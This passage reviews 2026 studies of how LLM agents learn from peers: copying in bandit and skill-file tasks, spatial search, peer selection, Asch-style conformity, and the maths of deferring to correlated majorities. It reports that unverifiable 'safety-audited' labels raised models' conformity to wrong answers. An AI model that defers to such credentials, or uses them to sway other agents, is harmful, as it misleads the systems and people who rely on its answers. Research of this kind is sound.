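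To check that learning from peers could help, Jha and colleagues first ran a hand-designed learner based on the UCB method. It applies the UCB bonus for seldom-tried options twice, first to choose a source of information (itself or one of its peers) and then to choose an arm. If it chooses a peer, it adds that peer's last arm and reward to its own records before choosing an arm. Over 100 rounds, it earned a total of 25.7 more reward than the same learner without peers, mainly because it found good arms sooner.

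Three language models did not benefit in this way. The table shows how populations that could watch peers differed from populations of the same model that could not:

| | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round at equal cost, ΔJ(C) | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |
| Total reward over 100 rounds | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Reward per token | −30% ± 13 | −42% ± 12 | −52% ± 8 |

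(The margins are one standard error over eight runs.)

After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's loss of reward per token was statistically significant. The results for Qwen and Ministral are compatible with either a small gain or a small loss at equal token use. The comparison with the hand-designed learner also favours the learner, because it uses no tokens to watch its peers. Its gain shows that the peers' results contained useful information, but not that the information was worth the tokens a language model uses to obtain it.

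### Good copies, narrow search

In 93% of the cases where Jha and colleagues could compare the two, the copied arm that a GPT-OSS agent pulled was better than the best arm it had found on its own, so the models did not fail by copying bad arms. This figure probably overstates the benefit of copying somewhat, because an agent that has explored little has only a poor arm of its own for comparison.

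One problem was that the populations explored too little. Once GPT-OSS agents could see good arms, they concentrated on those and tried far fewer of the others than agents working alone did. Qwen populations also used fewer arms for much of the run. As in Rogers' paradox, copying helped the copier but left the group with fewer discoveries to share.

The other problem was that Qwen agents able to watch peers sometimes used up their token budget deciding whether and whom to watch. As a result, they completed a pull in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for agents that could not watch.

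Jha and colleagues tested a separate fix for each problem in both kinds of population. The first fix reserved half of every agent's tokens for pulling an arm. This raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents completed a pull by about 20 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then gained slightly from watching peers, but GPT-OSS still did worse with peers than without.

The second remedy blocked watching in a random 15% of cases and made the agent instead pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's social populations then used more arms, but still did not reliably beat solo ones. Ministral's reward rose by 1.03 per round in solo populations but by only 0.33 in social ones. The forced search also made Ministral's agents less likely to complete a pull, which harmed the social populations more than the solo ones.

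These results suggest that the models also have trouble weighing what they observe from peers against what they discover themselves, although the experiments do not isolate this step. Exploring less does not always reduce reward, at least in the short run. In a version with practically unlimited arms, all three models made fewer discoveries of their own when they could watch peers, but GPT-OSS earned about 0.8 more per round (standard error 0.5). This advantage disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

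### Copying and revising skill files

A skill file of written instructions can improve as it passes from one agent to another, whereas a bandit arm is worth the same however many agents copy it. In their second study, Jha and colleagues asked whether this potential for improvement makes copying more worthwhile.

Groups of five agents worked on a test in which an answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill file, measure how well one worked on 100 practice questions, or leave its files alone. Social agents could also copy the file a peer had just used and see its practice score. The researchers then measured accuracy on 200 other questions:

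| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent watching a peer | 36% | 8% |
| Gain in accuracy at equal cost (points) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Average gain in accuracy during learning (points) | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Gain in final accuracy (points) | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Surviving lineages, with peers and without | 1.0 and 4.8 | 2.3 and 5.0 |

Neither model's agents were clearly more accurate at equal cost when they could watch peers than when they worked alone. GLM's agents found useful skills sooner with peers to watch, but solo agents had largely caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's agents used about a third fewer tokens when they could watch peers, partly because the study required every new revision, but not copied files, to go through the 100 practice questions.

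The last row of the table shows how much the groups came to depend on a few discoveries. A lineage is all the files that descend from one agent's first revision of the starting file. At the end of a run, five solo agents had almost five separate lineages between them, while five GPT-OSS agents that could copy had only one. Agents did build on one another's work, though nearly all of that work started from one or two early ideas. Among the final files, 83% for GPT-OSS and 57% for GLM had at some point been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again.

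GLM's agents did most of their watching early on, so Jha and colleagues tested whether early watching caused the faster start. They gave each agent four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. With GLM, spreading them out led to a final accuracy 2.4 points higher than early copying and 3.0 points higher than working alone. The differences for GPT-OSS were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. Waiting gives peers time to produce something worth copying: 21% of the files that GLM's agents copied early were the unrevised file everyone started with, compared with 4% when copying was spread out.

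The models also showed little sign of making good choices about which peers to watch. Both mostly watched the peers at the top of the list, whose practice scores were no better than anyone else's. The list was always in the same order, so the results don't show whether the models preferred those particular peers or whichever peers were listed first.

Jha and colleagues also let simple rules decide when to copy, and choosing well may not have mattered much. A UCB rule and a random choice of source both used 76–78% fewer tokens than a standard program that improves skills without peers, and their final accuracy was within about a point of that program's. The UCB rule had no clear advantage over the random one. One likely reason is that copying had made the peers nearly identical, so their practice scores typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

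### Following neighbours across a map

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) also found that groups of language models lose diversity quickly. Sixteen agents searched a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each cell had a payoff between 0 and 100, and one peak was worth 100. Each agent saw all the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours in a network. He and colleagues took the design from Mason and Watts's experiment with human groups and used the records from that experiment for comparison.

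They counted an agent as copying when its choice lay within a distance of 3 cells of any neighbour's choice in the previous round. They then measured how closely each agent's rate of copying went with its payoff:

| | Choices that counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 77% | 0.25 |
| Same model, told to start at a random cell | 86% | 0.42 |
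| Two statistical search programs | 74% and 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |

The language models copied the most, and their copying was the least connected to success. By the last round, language-model agents were on average 2 or 3 cells apart, compared with 10 in the human groups, but the language-model groups had often gathered in the wrong place. The model without the extra instruction came within a point of the peak in 25–54% of games, depending on how rugged the landscape was, while the statistical programs did so in 91–99%.

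He and colleagues conclude that the models copied a neighbour's position largely regardless of its reward. Their data cannot fully establish this, because they define copying only by an agent's distance from a neighbour. An agent counts as copying even if it reaches a peak by itself and a neighbour is already there, or if it simply stays put beside a neighbour. This may also explain part of the strong correlation for the statistical programs, since agents that found the peak stayed on it along with their neighbours. The human groups also searched different landscapes. The models' failure to find the peak is firmer evidence that they searched too narrowly.

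Much of the agents' trouble came from their first moves, before they had anyone to copy. When they were not told to start at random, they chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so sixteen agents together learned the payoff of only one cell. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, whereas the best and worst communication networks differed by less than 3 points. The study used one model and one form of prompt, so other models may not start in the centre.

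### Learning which peer to ask

Jha's agents could have watched almost any peer with similar results. The choice matters more when some peers know things others do not. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested a simple case in which a language model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers over 50 rounds. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see how each had done so far.

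Three models, including GPT-5, tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it. A UCB rule explored more and usually came to favour the better peer. The two peers are hard to tell apart, since even after 25 questions each, the better one would be ahead only about three times in four. Choosing the worse peer was therefore understandable, but the models had too little evidence to stop checking.

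The same pattern appeared when four different models discussed hard science questions. GPT-5 turned to a much smaller Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. In another test, ten agents each saw only part of the information needed to answer a question, and the useful part went to a different agent each time. Models that chose their own peers did worse than models that consulted peers at random, although they were prompted to balance exploration with exploitation.

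Choi and colleagues' remedy, MACE, takes the choice away from the language model. For each peer, it calculates

θ · x + α · √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

and consults the peer with the highest total. The list of numbers x describes the situation: how much the peer's last answer differs from the agent's own, how unusual that answer is in the group, how useful the peer has been before, and how far the discussion has gone. The first term predicts the reward from consulting the peer, using weights θ learned from experience. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as A, a record of past consultations with that peer, fills up with similar situations, and α sets its size.

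MACE did better than both random choice and the models' own choices. It kept its advantage after the weights stopped changing and on a related set of questions it had not trained on. But learning the weights requires checking after each consultation whether the agent's answer improved, which can only be done on questions with known answers.

An agent that consults better peers may not answer better, because it still has to use what it hears. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) studied these two steps separately. Six agents each saw one passage, and the same two agents always had the useful passages. The agents used MACE for 40 questions and then answered 40 more, either with the records from the first set or starting afresh.

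Agents that kept their records directed more of their consultations to another agent with a useful passage, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points with Gemma-4-31B. Random choice would direct 28% of consultations to such an agent. The final answers did not detectably improve. Their score, which measures how many words they share with the correct answer, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and by +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). Because the shift in consultations was small, it could have raised scores only slightly, and the experiment may have missed a modest gain.

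Records can also go out of date. In another test with a smaller Qwen model, Chu and colleagues moved the useful passages to other agents after the first 40 questions. The estimated effect of keeping the records was 1.4 points worse than when the passages were not moved, but the interval was −3.5 to +0.7, so it is unclear whether outdated records did harm.

*Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a similar record of each peer's past reliability, which can guide whom an agent consults and how much each peer's vote counts. The record gives little guidance when the evidence is ambiguous. Like MACE and the stored records, Σ-Mem works without retraining the language model. These methods therefore show that a separate program can help choose peers, but not that language models can learn to choose well themselves.

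### Giving way to a majority

Agents often can't choose whom they hear from, because the system shows them everyone's answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested what happens when those answers are wrong. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people judged the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the others about 32% of the time.

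Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks. A model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it again in a fresh conversation, this time including the answers of seven supposed participants who had all picked the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that option.

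The average rate was 13.3%. Models conformed more on tasks that other models found harder (the average rank correlation was 0.48). Part of this pattern may be reasonable. Suppose a model knows the answer to 30% of the questions in a hard task and guesses among four options on the rest. It will be right 47.5% of the time, and more than a third of its right answers will be lucky guesses. It has little reason to keep a guess when seven people agree on a different answer.

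It is harder to justify the effect of who the participants supposedly were. The researchers added labels that placed each participant either in the model's own group or in another one. Some labels distinguished AI systems from people, or one family of models from another. Others had no meaning at all, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Averaged over the three kinds of label, the conformity rates were:

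| Who gave the wrong answer | All seven agreed | One dissenter from the majority's group was right | One dissenter from the other group was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

Models followed their own group more and the other group less, even when the groups differed only by a colour label. The exception was human majorities, which they did not significantly discount. When the model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to follow its group. In Asch's experiment, a single dissenter reduced conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. Without group labels, a dissenter did not change the models' conformity on average, although models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less.

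Claims of trustworthiness mattered more than group labels. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and did not mention the model's own status. It fell to 6.2% when the majority lacked the credential. The models could not check such a claim, so any agent could gain influence by making it.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved the conformity rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Reasoning may also make models ignore good advice. Soffer and colleagues cite *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) as evidence that it makes models less likely to accept a correct majority's answer too. Qu and colleagues found that a wrong majority made models abandon correct answers much more often than a correct majority made them abandon wrong ones.

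All of Soffer's participants, or all but one, were scripted to always give wrong answers. The experiment can therefore show that models yield to bad evidence, but not whether they defer too much or too little in general. An agent that never conformed would score perfectly here but would learn nothing from peers who were right.

### When is it sound to defer?

Whether an agent should defer to others depends on how sure it is, how reliable they are, and whether they reached their answers independently. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, which is odds of 4 to 1. Seven peers all say no, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, each peer multiplies the odds in favour of no by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and all seven multiply them by 1.5⁷, or about 17. The odds are then about 17 to 4 in favour of no, a probability of 81%, so the agent should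 change its answer.

This reasoning fails if the peers tend to make the same mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent voices N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two voices. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two different models at 0.591. Using N_eff in place of the number of peers gives a rough idea of what this means for the agent:

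| The seven peers are | They count as | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 voices | 81% |
| Different language models | 1.5 voices | 32% |
| Copies of one model | 1.1 voices | 28% |

In the last two cases, the agent should keep its own answer. The correlations vary from task to task, but other studies also find a lot of overlap. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models judging texts was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

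The calculation changes again if the agent is itself another copy of the same model. Its disagreement with seven copies may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If the model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, the majority of seven attempts will be correct 87% of the time, so a copy that disagrees should usually adopt the majority's answer. If the model is correct in only 30% of attempts, the majority will be correct just 13% of the time. Deferring to copies therefore reduces occasional errors but makes the model repeat its usual errors more often. The agent cannot tell from the votes which kind of question it faces.

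Language models may be most easily misled by errors they are already prone to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares sources that are wrong equally often and finds that the most harmful is the one whose wrong answers match those the receiving model already leaned towards, because the model adopts these most readily. The agent can mistake such an answer for independent confirmation.

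Using different models helps, but it does not guarantee that the majority will be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the votes of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that shared errors can leave a majority vote with an error rate that adding voters cannot remove.

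### Better for the agent, worse for the group

Copying can leave the group knowing less even when it is the right decision for each agent. Suppose 100 agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each sees all the earlier answers. If the first two agree, the third is more likely to be right if it copies them, whatever its own evidence suggests, and the same is true of every later agent. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two were.

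Eventually two answers agree, and every later agent copies that answer. It is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent answering alone, so each copier benefits. But the copied answers add no new evidence. If all 100 agents had answered independently, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, and that the system combine these answers before the agents discuss them. Committing first also keeps labels and credentials from influencing the first round. In a search task, the equivalent is to let agents search separately before they copy. Consistent with this, Jha and colleagues got better results from GLM's agents when they spread the agents' copying over the whole run.

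Separate answers are useful only to the extent that the agents contribute different things. At a correlation of 0.906, a hundred copies of one model are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent agents, even if no copy has seen another's answer. In Choi and Chu's experiments, by contrast, copies of one model were given different passages, so a peer could have information that the agent lacked.
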